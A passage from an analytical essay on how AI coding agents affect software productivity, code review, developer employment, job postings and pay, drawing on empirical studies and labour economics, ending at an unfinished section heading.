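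| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues then combined these effects with those of agents that work unattended. In total, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

Line counts probably exaggerate the real gain, since agents tend to write verbose code. Release counts probably understate it, because a version with five new features counts the same as a version with one. The results also differ by tool. Releases rose by 29% for people who adopted the agent Claude Code, but hardly at all for users of GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

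To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model software as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with new effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of checking it, combining it and preparing it for release. By their estimates, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9%.

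Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, well above that ceiling, so they must have helped with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the middle stages, where files, commits and pull requests increased far more than their model would predict if agents only wrote code. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product as the tools improve.

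Their σ measures how well code from one stage can replace effort at the next, whereas the σ in the Hicks–Marshall rule measures how readily companies replace people with AI across the whole process. A low value of one makes a low value of the other more plausible, but the 19% gain calculated earlier is only an illustration.

Public GitHub projects include a lot of hobby work, so company data are more relevant to jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Their data came from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams, and covered about 300 million events such as code changes, task updates and meetings. They compared firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. This comparison is sound if the timing of adoption had little to do with how fast a firm was growing.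 They consider that plausible because legal and security approval takes much longer at some firms than at others.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older AI assistants had smaller effects, and only their 9% increase in commits was statistically significant. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and larger projects that teams marked as complete. Teams mark a task as complete once its code is in use. The increases were small and could easily be due to chance, and for agents the study could rule out a gain of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that teams were taking on bigger tasks, which would have hidden some of the gain.

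A gain below 12% is roughly what the cost-share formula predicts from 30% more code. If coding takes 30% of developers' time and becomes 1.3 times as fast, they can finish only about 7% more work, even if every other stage runs as smoothly as before. Chen and Stratton's estimates don't rule out a gain of that size, so the output figures alone don't prove that any stage after coding got worse.

Their data on code review are better evidence of a bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of code updates needed revision. So part of the time developers saved on writing code went into checking and correcting it.

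Chen and Stratton found that agents had no significant effect on employment. They could rule out a decline of more than 2.9% across all staff. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a decline of more than 13.8%, so firms could have cut one engineer in ten because of AI without contradicting it.

### A company that automated its reviews

A company that doesn't have enough reviewers can also use AI to review code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that did this on a large scale. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit the use of AI tools, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

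By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute only part of this doubling to individual developers' use of AI. They estimate that adopting AI tools raised a developer's output by 46%, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months.

Any numerical target encourages people to game it, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but He and colleagues found little sign of that. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the additional pull requests were mostly new features and bug fixes. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. They had no measure of how useful the extra code was.

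Pull requests across the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more superficial. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment held steady at about half.

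When human review became scarce, the company used less of it per change and substituted AI review, and its output kept growing. Developers didn't have to undo changes or make fixes after merging more often than before, which is an encouraging sign that the AI reviews were good enough. But these are crude measures of quality, because poor design and obscure security flaws can take years to cause trouble.

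The gains also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. The newer repositories used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a bank with decades of old code probably has a lower *k* than a start-up and needs more human time for each change.

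The company's spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month. If a developer costs $160,000 a year, AI made up about 6% of the combined cost of developer and AI at the April rate. At that share, even halving the price of AI would have little direct effect on demand for labour, whichever of ε and σ is larger. The range of tasks that AI could do mattered much more to this company than the price it paid.

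### Decide, execute, deliver

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed argument that people will stay necessary. They describe software work as a sandwich with three layers. A team decides what to build, designs and writes the program, and delivers a product that it has tested and can maintain. AI has made the middle layer much thinner, but they expect the outer two to keep needing people however capable AI becomes.

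They identify three bottlenecks. The first is that people have to decide and specify what the software should do, weighing users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. The second is that people have to verify the result and answer for it. The third is that both jobs require a deep understanding of the code, the business and the conditions in which the software will run, which takes time to build up.

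The argument goes back to "No Silver Bullet", a 1986 essay by the computer scientist Fred Brooks. Brooks distinguished between accidental complexity, which comes from clumsy tools such as awkward programming languages, and essential complexity, which comes from the difficulty of working out exactly what a program should do. Better tools remove only the accidental part, so he expected no single technology, including AI, to make programmers ten times as productive.

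The cost-share formula shows how strong Brooks's argument is. If *c* is the accidental share of the work, removing all of it makes developers 1/(1 − *c*) times as productive. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental complexity makes up at least 90% of the work. If it makes up half, removing it all would only double productivity.

Brooks's distinction is about where the difficulty comes from, though, not who has to deal with it. Deciding how a payroll program should treat an employee who moves abroad halfway through a month is essential complexity, because no programming language removes the question. An agent that has read the tax rules and the company's contracts might still answer it. For forty years tools could not do essential work at all, so the distinction was also a good guide to what people would have to do, but it may be a much worse guide to what agents can't do.

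Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will take over more decisions, but argue that a decision anyone can delegate to AI no longer gives a company an advantage over its competitors. They expect people to move up to harder decisions, and see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex. That is a good reason to expect some human decisions to remain valuable, but a weaker reason to expect many jobs. If one person can choose what a hundred agents build, very few people would still be making the highest-level decisions.

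Accountability raises a similar problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think current AI is too unreliable for teams to release critical software that they haven't tested and understood. They cite a study of coding-agent sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code made it into users' commits. When users neither supervised the agent nor reviewed its code, the commits introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of human-only commits. The developers had volunteered to share their data, so they may not be typical.

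Better AI could weaken the technical case for human checking. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society can still choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. Liability rules already push in that direction. But a rule requiring someone to sign off on a program does not determine how many hours that person spends on it. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people still approved many of the changes, often without any written comment.

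Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless expect demand for software engineers to hold up and perhaps grow, because they think demand for software is very elastic and σ is low. If both are true, the Hicks–Marshall rule supports their conclusion. The size of ε is uncertain, for the reasons given earlier. Their case for a low σ relies partly on Demirer and colleagues' finding that much more code led to only 30% more releases. This is good evidence about the tools in that study, but evidence that people are a bottleneck today cannot establish Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger claim that better capabilities alone will not overcome the remaining bottlenecks.

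### When AI decides and checks

OpenAI's own experience is a useful test because its staff have early access to powerful models and strong reasons to use them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours.

Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored the training of AI models. They failed 75% of the time when they wrote complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

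At OpenAI, the agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at writing inference code. The sandwich argument would suggest the opposite, since monitoring is a form of checking, which should be hard to automate, while writing inference code is execution, the layer that AI has supposedly compressed. How routine a task is and how quickly an agent can tell whether it has succeeded may be better predictors, because some checking is routine and some coding requires a deep understanding of a complicated system.

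These figures don't show that OpenAI could do without its researchers. They cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and choosing them is part of the deciding layer. With a success rate of 46%, somebody also has to find out which tasks failed, unless the failures are obvious. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI says "humans are still central to AI development", and that the heaviest users have agent bills of up to $23,000 a day. That is far more than a researcher's daily pay, so for these users AI's share of the cost is already much higher than at the company He and colleagues studied.

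If agents still fail at three quarters of these coding tasks on inference code, better agents could take over a good deal more work from people. The failures also weaken the claim that AI has already removed most of the work from the middle layer, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for thinking that even instant, perfect execution would change little.

Human checking is declining in some open-source projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that publish AI software on GitHub. The share of pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80% for those with no trace of AI, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. Weighting the data by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific AI users account for it. Among contributors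 the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

A project may use less human review because AI has learned to review well or because the project is accepting more risk. The effect on demand for reviewers is the same at first. But if unreviewed code later causes expensive failures, companies may bring people back, which would raise the human share of the work again.

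### Why σ can change

Estimates of σ reflect the tools and working habits of a particular period. Demirer and colleagues fitted their value of 0.25 to 2022 data on autocomplete alone, because autocomplete affects only the writing of code and so gives the cleanest test of their model. No widely used tool could then take on a whole task, submit the changes or review somebody else's, so human effort at the later stages was hard to replace. An agent that can review code changes how far tools can replace people at the stage that had been holding production back.

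*Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025; this is a different Narayanan) assumes that σ rises as AI improves, growing with the logarithm of the computing power behind it. Because computing power grows exponentially, σ then rises by the same amount, φ, each year and reaches 1 after 1/φ years.

A σ of 1 matters in their model because customers choose between AI-made and human-made products. If σ is below 1, AI's share of total revenue shrinks as its price falls. If σ is above 1, its share approaches 100%. Narayanan and Pace therefore suspect that AI companies' talk of the Jevons paradox could be "a sleight-of-hand". Companies that predict much greater use of AI are making a claim about demand, but the scale of their investments makes more sense if they expect AI to replace a great deal of human work.

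Their rough starting values imply that φ is about 0.05 a year, so σ would take 20 years to reach 1. It could take much less time, because the figure for computing growth counts only more efficient algorithms, not better hardware or higher spending. If total computing power grew three times as fast, σ would reach 1 in under seven years. More importantly, they assumed the link between computing power and σ and did not measure it. The model is useful for showing that σ can cross a threshold while the price of AI falls smoothly, but it cannot predict when that will happen to programming.

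Even if the technology doesn't change, σ tends to be higher over several years than over a few months. A company that has just bought coding agents still has the same review rules, contracts and teams, so its developers produce more code and then wait for approval. Later it can rewrite the rules, split its systems into parts that are easier to test, or replace fewer of the people who leave. Demirer and colleagues measured effects up to 30 weeks after adoption, and their model holds human effort at the later stages fixed. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its output, even with unlimited AI tools and pressure from senior management. Studies that cover only the first few months will tend to measure companies before they have reorganised, and so make people look harder to replace than they are in the long run.

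## What has happened to the number of software jobs since 2022

Chen and Stratton's data on firms were too imprecise to rule out sizeable cuts in engineering jobs. US national statistics, which cover far more people, show that the number of software developers has kept rising since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but programming jobs as a whole have grown much more slowly than before.

### Counting developers

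By Bessen's count, the number of developers reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026. That was over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared, which implies growth of roughly 5.5% a year.

Official figures published later in 2026 are lower and show slower growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* puts the number of software developer jobs at 1,717,800 in 2025, only 1.4% more than the 1,693,800 that O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives for 2024.

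Bessen's monthly series probably comes from the government's household survey, in which people describe their own jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which is based on a survey of employers, reports 1,687,890 developers in May 2025. The employer survey leaves out self-employed people, but they are unlikely to explain the gap of 800,000 between the two counts. Some people who call themselves software developers probably have another title in their employer's records. The employer survey also combines six rounds of answers going back to November 2022, so it would be slow to show a sudden rise or fall.

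The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, down from the 16% it expected a year earlier for 2024 to 2034. Neither number is much use as a forecast of AI's effects, because the bureau assumes in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology will progress at its historical pace. It makes this assumption because it has no data on how AI will affect productivity in different industries. The bureau warns that if technology advances much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

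Employment in computer systems design, the contracting industry that employs more developers than any other industry, peaked at 2.48 million in March 2023 and had fallen 5% to 2.36 million by September 2026, according to *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026). The source is a programmer's blog post based on official data. The total includes the industry's accountants, salespeople and managers, so it can fall even while the number of developers rises.

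### Coders compared with their coworkers

Measuring AI's effect on jobs requires an estimate of how many there would have been without it. Crane and Soto (2026) made one for the US Federal Reserve in *AI and Coder Employment* by comparing people who write code with other workers in the same industries.

Crane and Soto's group of "coders" is much broader than software developers. O*NET, a Labor Department database, rates how important programming is to each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5. Crane and Soto included the occupations that scored above about 2.8, which employed about 5.7 million people, or 3.7% of the workforce. Software developers and a broad category of computer scientists and web developers make up about 70% of the group. The rest includes system administrators and astronomers. O*NET has no programming score for software developers, and its list of their tasks hardly mentions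 code, so Crane and Soto added them by hand. This was reasonable because developers who described their own duties in a census survey often mentioned writing code.

The next step was to work out how many coders there would be if each industry's coders had grown in line with its other staff. Suppose 60% of coders work for software contractors and 40% for banks. If the contractors' other staff grow by 5% and the banks' other staff don't grow at all, coders should grow by

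0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0% = 3%.

If the number of coders grows by only 1%, something has reduced its growth by 2 percentage points without affecting their coworkers. Crane and Soto did this calculation for every industry each month and added up the results to get a counterfactual, an estimate of what coder employment would have been without any shock specific to coders. A fall in demand for an industry's products should affect coders and their coworkers alike, whereas a tool that writes code should mostly affect coders.

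| Industries | Coder growth a year before ChatGPT | Coder growth a year after | Change in growth relative to the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% | 1.0% | −3.2 points |
| Over 10% of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | −3.6 points |
| Others | 3.9% | 1.9% | −3.0 points |

Coder employment therefore kept growing, but at about a fifth of its earlier rate. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* understates the slowdown in its title and then wrongly describes coder employment as falling.

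Employment of coders can rise even if AI is slowing its growth. At 1% a year, 100 coders become 103 after three years. If growth had been 3.2 percentage points higher each year, there would be 113, so the group is 10 jobs short despite having gained 3. Crane and Soto estimate the national shortfall at about 500,000 jobs. They do not conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs from the economy, because many people who would have become coders found other work, some of it in management jobs that may now involve more coding.

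Bessen's numbers can also be reconciled with theirs. If coder employment grew by about 1% a year, the whole group gained fewer than 200,000 jobs, while software developers alone gained over 400,000. The other coding occupations must then have lost about 200,000. Some of that loss may be relabelling, since the job title "computer programmer" has been in decline for decades. The boom in developer jobs partly reflects losses in neighbouring occupations.

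### How solid is the 3-point estimate?

Crane and Soto ran a placebo test on the fifth of workers whose jobs are least exposed to AI. If their method were picking up a general upheaval after the pandemic, these workers should also have fallen further behind, but in the main test they did not. When Crane and Soto dropped 2022 and 2023 from the data, growth slowed by about 1 point a year for the placebo group, compared with 4.4 points for coders.

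The counterfactual seems to overpredict growth in general, because even before ChatGPT the placebo group was falling behind it by almost 4 points a year, and coders by about 1 point. The estimate therefore depends on the gap widening faster after 2022, and can't be used to work out how many coders there "should" be.

The timing only roughly matches the arrival of AI. The gap between actual and expected employment widened significantly only in mid-2024, which is plausible if companies waited to see how good the tools became. But a formal test for breaks in the data dated the relevant break to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto think the test picked up the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI. The result also depends on how coders are defined. When they made the group a quarter larger or smaller, the effect usually stayed negative but lost statistical significance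 in about half of the tests.

A bigger problem is that the industry figures come from the household survey, which is small for this purpose. Crane and Soto also report figures from the much larger survey of employers' payrolls, in which total employment in coder-intensive industries fell by about 1% a year after ChatGPT. The household survey has coders in such industries falling by only 0.1% a year. Together, these figures would mean that coders did slightly better than their coworkers. The two surveys define industries differently, so this comparison doesn't refute the 3-point estimate, but it makes the estimate look less certain than the paper's margins of error imply. A slowdown in coder employment is well established, but it is less clear how much of it was specific to coders.

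### Vacancies fell, then recovered

Job postings respond faster than employment does. On the job site Indeed, US postings for software developers peaked on 28 February 2022 at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level and then fell by around 70%. Pallás calculates that 53% of the fall came before ChatGPT was released.

Since then the trend has reversed. Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, reported in July 2026 that software postings had risen by almost 15% since late February 2025, when Anthropic launched the coding agent Claude Code. Postings for all jobs fell by 7% over the same period. Software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level, while postings overall were about back to theirs. In Pallás's later data, which run to 9 October 2026, software postings were up 28% since May 2025.

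The recovery extends beyond the United States. In Britain, software postings rose by 14% between January 2025 and the summer of 2026 while vacancies overall fell by about 10%, according to Indeed data that Fortune (2026) reported. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of postings was rising in most of the large developed economies it analysed, but not in Germany or France. In Germany, the share was still falling in June 2026.

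By November 2026 the recovery had stalled at technology companies. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data on openings at more than 9,000 of them worldwide. Open engineering jobs grew by 29% during 2024 and 15% during 2025, but by only 2.5% in the most recent year, and there were fewer than in March. Indeed's figures cover employers of all kinds in one country, so both series can be right.

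Postings are an imperfect measure of jobs, because one advertisement can fill ten positions and some advertise positions that nobody intends to fill. Pallás cites an estimate by the recruiting-software company Greenhouse that such "ghost jobs" make up 18–22% of postings on its platform. In Rachitsky's data, engineering openings have risen by 44% since January 2024, while hiring has fallen by 17%. This may be because good engineers have become harder to recruit, as Rachitsky concludes, or because employers are advertising speculatively or have become pickier.

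### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates on 16 March 2022, two weeks after software job postings peaked, and took its rate from near zero to 5.33% within about a year and a half. A company that builds software pays developers now and earns the money back over years, so higher rates make fewer projects worthwhile. The start of the slump matches the timing of the rate increases far better than that of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

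Companies had also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) compared several fields and found that software was the only one where vacancies more than doubled in 2022. When people went back to shops and restaurants, online businesses grew less than planned. Crane and Soto found that industries that grew fast before the pandemic generally grew somewhat more slowly afterwards, and that the coder-intensive ones fit this pattern exactly. So at least their total employment can be explained without AI.

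Crane and Soto's counterfactual removes the effects of interest rates and over-hiring only if these affected every kind of worker in an industry equally, which they may not have. If they affected developers more, the resulting drop in developer jobs would look like an effect of AI in Crane and Soto's data. For example, a bank that cancels a software project because interest rates have risen needs fewer developers but just as many branch staff, and a company that hired too many engineers in 2021 will correct the mistake by hiring fewer engineers.

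A change in tax law created a similar bias. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for research spending, which includes developers' salaries, over five years. This made developers more expensive in the short run, and Congress did not reverse it until July 2025. The two studies that Crane and Soto cite conflict on whether the rule reduced research spending. Crane and Soto also found a similar slowdown in industries that employ few coders, where the rule should have mattered less, which they treat as some evidence that the rule was not the main cause. The reversal also makes the recovery in job postings harder to interpret, because it came soon after the recovery began and would have encouraged hiring regardless of AI's effect.

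Offshoring is the hardest rival explanation to assess. If an American company moves its programming to Poland or India but keeps sales and finance at home, coders become a smaller share of its domestic staff. In Crane and Soto's historical tests, their method detects a shock to data entry clerks from the 1990s onwards, which they think came partly from offshoring. The method can't distinguish offshoring from automation, and Crane and Soto do not measure how many coding jobs have moved abroad since 2022.

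These explanations don't rule out an effect of AI. Interest rates and over-hiring are probably the main reasons postings collapsed in 2022, but AI is a more plausible cause of the gap that opened in 2024, two years after the initial shock of higher rates.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Several companies have blamed layoffs on AI when they had other reasons to cut staff. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* examines three cases from 2026. In February, the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder Jack Dorsey said that AI made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In April, Snap's chief executive cited AI when the company laid off about 1,000 people. Snap has lost money every year since going public in 2017, and an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts. Of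 the jobs cut, 150 were in its augmented-reality division rather than spread across the programming staff. When the software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press, not the company, linked the cuts to AI, and Intuit's chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI".

Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, in a notice covering 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state.

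The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons US employers give for job cuts. BenefitsPRO (2025) reports that employers cited AI for 54,694 of the 1,170,821 cuts they announced between January and November 2025, or just under 5%. In March 2026 they cited it more than any other reason, for 15,341 cuts, or 25% of the month's total, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, a running log of these reports. The figures cover all occupations, so they don't measure lost programming jobs.

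It's hard to believe that AI caused a quarter of all job cuts in the country and almost none in New York, and neither source is a good measure of AI's effect. Employers have an incentive to exaggerate AI's role in public. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it is received better than financial trouble. The New York figures may understate AI's role, since a company has little to gain from ticking the box.

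### Why hiring is more informative

Even if companies explained their layoffs honestly, those explanations would leave out most of AI's effect on jobs, because a company that needs fewer developers can usually just hire fewer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that layoffs require severance pay and damage morale. Layoffs also remove the people who understand the company's systems, and the company needs those people to use AI well.

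The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers over the next decade. Growth accounts for only about 18,500 of these. The other 87,600, equal to 4.6% of the workforce, replace people who retire or change occupations. If employers stopped filling them, the occupation could shrink by over 4% a year without layoffs. A much smaller cut in hiring would be enough to produce the slowdown that Crane and Soto found.

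By Rachitsky's figures, US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 they hired in 2022, and the number fell every year in between. This does not mean that the number of jobs has fallen, since a developer who leaves one bank for another counts as a hire but adds no job. When fewer people change employers, hiring drops even if every company keeps the same number of staff. Raymond and Dillon's finding that Copilot reduced technical hiring while headcount held steady may be an example. The best evidence is therefore slower growth in employment, which reflects weak hiring but not moves between companies.

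Managers can also slow hiring because they expect AI to save work, before it has saved any. In a survey of over 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff reductions in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Crane and Soto note that it can be rational for a company that expects to need fewer people to stop hiring early, because it avoids paying to hire workers and then paying again to let them go. If the expected savings don't happen, some of these jobs should come back.

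### What the job numbers imply about demand

Crane and Soto's estimate reveals little about whether demand is elastic, though it is sometimes taken as evidence against the Jevons argument. If AI makes software cheaper and customers respond by buying much more, software companies will hire more staff of every kind. That raises the counterfactual, so the method counts the growth as the industry's and not as an effect of AI. Bank tellers are the clearest example. Their number stayed roughly flat after cash machines spread, partly because the savings made it more attractive to open new branches. The method correctly shows a large negative shock to tellers, because each bank needed fewer of them relative to its other staff, but it counts none of the growth in banking as an effect of cash machines. In the terms used earlier, the 3 points mostly measure substitution, σ, and leave out much of the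 effect of demand, ε.

Elastic demand should instead show up as growth in the industries that make software, but there was little sign of this in the first three years after ChatGPT. Employment at software publishers grew by 8.8% a year before the pandemic and hardly at all after ChatGPT. Over the same periods, employment in computer systems design went from growing by 3.3% a year to shrinking by 1.3%. High interest rates could have hidden some extra demand, and output can grow without more staff, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a claim that cheap code had already caused a hiring boom.

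Bessen's productivity figures suggest that AI's effect on output per worker can't explain the whole slowdown. Bessen estimates that output per developer grew about 2 points a year faster after 2022 than before. Even if customers had bought no extra software in response, this would have slowed employment growth by only about 2 points a year, while Crane and Soto estimate a slowdown of 3.2 points. If both estimates are roughly right, at least a third of the slowdown had other causes, such as hiring freezes in anticipation of AI, the tax change or the correction of over-hiring. The calculation is rough, because Bessen's developers are only part of Crane and Soto's coders and software output is hard to measure.

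Weak job growth since 2022 could mean that demand for software is inelastic, or that the savings from automating programming have not yet reached customers. Employment figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The recovery in developer job postings gives the optimists more support. Developer vacancies rose as coding agents spread, while other vacancies fell. If companies already had most of the software they wanted, we would expect developer vacancies to have fallen too. But according to Indeed Hiring Lab, 37% of the increase in the year to May 2026 came from jobs with AI in the title. Many of those jobs probably involve building AI products, which companies would want even if code had not become cheaper. The other 63% is better evidence for the Jevons argument, although most of the overall increase was in senior roles.

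The figures loosely fit Levie's forecast that many new engineering jobs would appear outside the technology industry. Coder employment stagnated in the software industry but still grew by 1.9% a year in industries where coders are a small minority. In 2026, openings stalled at technology companies while postings across the economy rose. However, growth outside the software industry was twice as fast before ChatGPT, so cheaper code has yet to produce the acceleration that Levie's argument requires.

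## Why pay follows scarcity rather than value

Even if cheaper code eventually creates more programming jobs, those jobs may not pay well. Pay depends on what one more worker would add and on how many people could do the job, so a skill can become more useful even as it pays less. People who invoke the Jevons paradox often assume instead that the people who make software will earn more as it becomes more important to the economy.

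### Water and diamonds

Nobody can live without water, yet it costs almost nothing, while diamonds are mostly ornaments and are very expensive. Jevons helped to solve this old puzzle in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), published six years after *The Coal Question*. He observed that "in ordinary circumstances we set no value on" water, because people usually have so much that a little more is hardly any use to them. In a drought they start to value it. Carl Menger in Vienna and Léon Walras in Lausanne developed the same theory independently, according to Econlib's biography of Jevons.

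Jevons distinguished the total value of what a person consumes from the value of the last bit, which he called the "final degree of utility" and economists now call marginal value. He imagined dividing a day's food into ten equal parts. Losing one part would hardly matter, losing a second would hurt, and losing nearly all would mean starvation. The total value of the food is enormous, but the marginal value of the tenth part is small.

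Price follows marginal value because one litre of water is as good as another. Suppose a household would pay $100 for its first 10 litres a day, which it drinks, but only 1 cent for the last 10, which it pours on the lawn. If 10 litres cost more than 1 cent, the household would stop watering the lawn. A supplier with plenty of water therefore has to charge 1 cent per 10 litres to sell it all, and the household gets its drinking water at the same price. Diamonds are expensive because they are so scarce that even the last one sold goes to somebody who values it highly.

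### From goods to wages

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose a firm has five possible jobs for developers, and any competent developer could do any of them.

| Job | What it adds per year |
|---|---|
| Keeping the billing system running | $1,000,000 |
| Fixing security flaws | $400,000 |
| Improving the online shop | $250,000 |
| Automating reports | $160,000 |
| Tidying up old internal tools | $90,000 |

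If developers cost $150,000 a year, the firm hires four. The one who looks after billing adds $1 million a year but earns the same $150,000 as the others, because the firm could give that job to any of them. If many more people learn to program and the going rate falls to $80,000, the firm hires a fifth. Its developers now add $1.9 million a year in total, up from $1.81 million, but each earns little more than half as much as before.

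A firm would lose money by paying a worker more than the value they add, so that value sets a ceiling on pay. Pay settles further below the ceiling when more people could do the job or when other employers would offer them less. If only one person understood the billing system, that person could ask for much more than $150,000.

The effect on the whole market depends on four numbers. Suppose that at the old rate of pay, employers want *x*% more workers and *y*% more people offer to do the work. Let δ be the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employers cut the number of workers they want when pay rises by 1%. Let ν be the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which the number of people offering to work rises when pay rises by 1%. If pay changes by *w*%, employers want *x* − δ*w*% more workers and *y* + ν*w*% more people offer to work. Pay settles where the two are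 equal, so

*w* = (*x* − *y*)/(ν + δ).

Suppose demand for developers rises by 20%, supply rises by 50%, and both elasticities are 1. Pay then falls by (50 − 20)/2, or 15%. Employment rises by 35%, because at the lower pay employers want 35% more developers rather than 20% more, and 35% more people are willing to do the work rather than 50% more. Developers' total earnings rise by about 15%, even though each developer earns less.

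These results are exact if supply and demand are straight lines. If the elasticities stay constant, pay falls by 11% and employment rises by 34%. The pay cut also depends on the values of the elasticities. Pay falls by 30% if both are 0.5, and by 5% if both are 3. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, because pay falls whenever supply grows more than demand.

A 20% rise in demand is close to the optimistic Hicks–Marshall example given earlier, in which buyers responded strongly to cheaper software and AI was a poor substitute for people. So even if ε is larger than σ, as the Jevons argument requires, developers' pay can fall if AI makes it much easier to become a developer.

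Some evidence suggests that AI increases the supply of skilled work. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) concludes that AI lets less skilled workers do tasks such as coding and data analysis, and that the resulting competition compresses pay at the top. The study covers many occupations in one city, so it is only indirect evidence about programmers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study of online freelancing that found more competition in programming-heavy markets after ChatGPT came out. Programmers were also taking on kinds of programming they had not done before, which increases the supply of each speciality even if nobody new enters the profession.

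### Valuable software that earns its authors nothing

Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free, has the largest gap between value and pay. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimated that writing the most widely used open-source programs once would cost $4.15 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that uses them had to write its own version. The larger figure exaggerates what companies would pay, because if the free programs disappeared, somebody would write replacements and sell them to everyone. Even so, companies get far more from this software than it cost to make, and many of the people who wrote it were unpaid.

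Open-source developers who do make money from their work usually do so indirectly. Someone reads a project's documentation, discovers its author, and then offers them a job, hires them as a consultant or buys a paid add-on. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is cutting off this income. In vibe coding, an AI agent picks and assembles open-source packages, and the user may never learn which ones it chose.

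In Koren and colleagues' model, developers publish a package only if the expected reward covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it. The number of published packages is proportional to the average reward per user, so if half of all users switch to an agent and developers earn nothing from them, the number of packages halves. A small advantage for AI is enough to make many users switch. With the paper's illustrative value for how readily users switch, an agent that is 20% more productive than using a package directly attracts about 65% of users. AI also makes packages cheaper to write, but in the model this does not make up for the lost income.

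The paper's best example is Tailwind CSS, a popular web design toolkit. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reported that documentation visits had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down by close to 80%. This is one company's experience, and the model's pessimistic result depends on package authors failing to find another way to charge. If only professional developers used AI and everyone else still visited the projects directly, the model would predict better open-source packages on average, but not more of them.

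Open source is an imperfect example of pay following scarcity, because the maintainers of an important package can be very hard to replace and still earn little. They have already given the code away, and copying it costs nothing. So scarcity raises pay only for people who can withhold their work from those who don't pay for it.

### More rides, lower earnings

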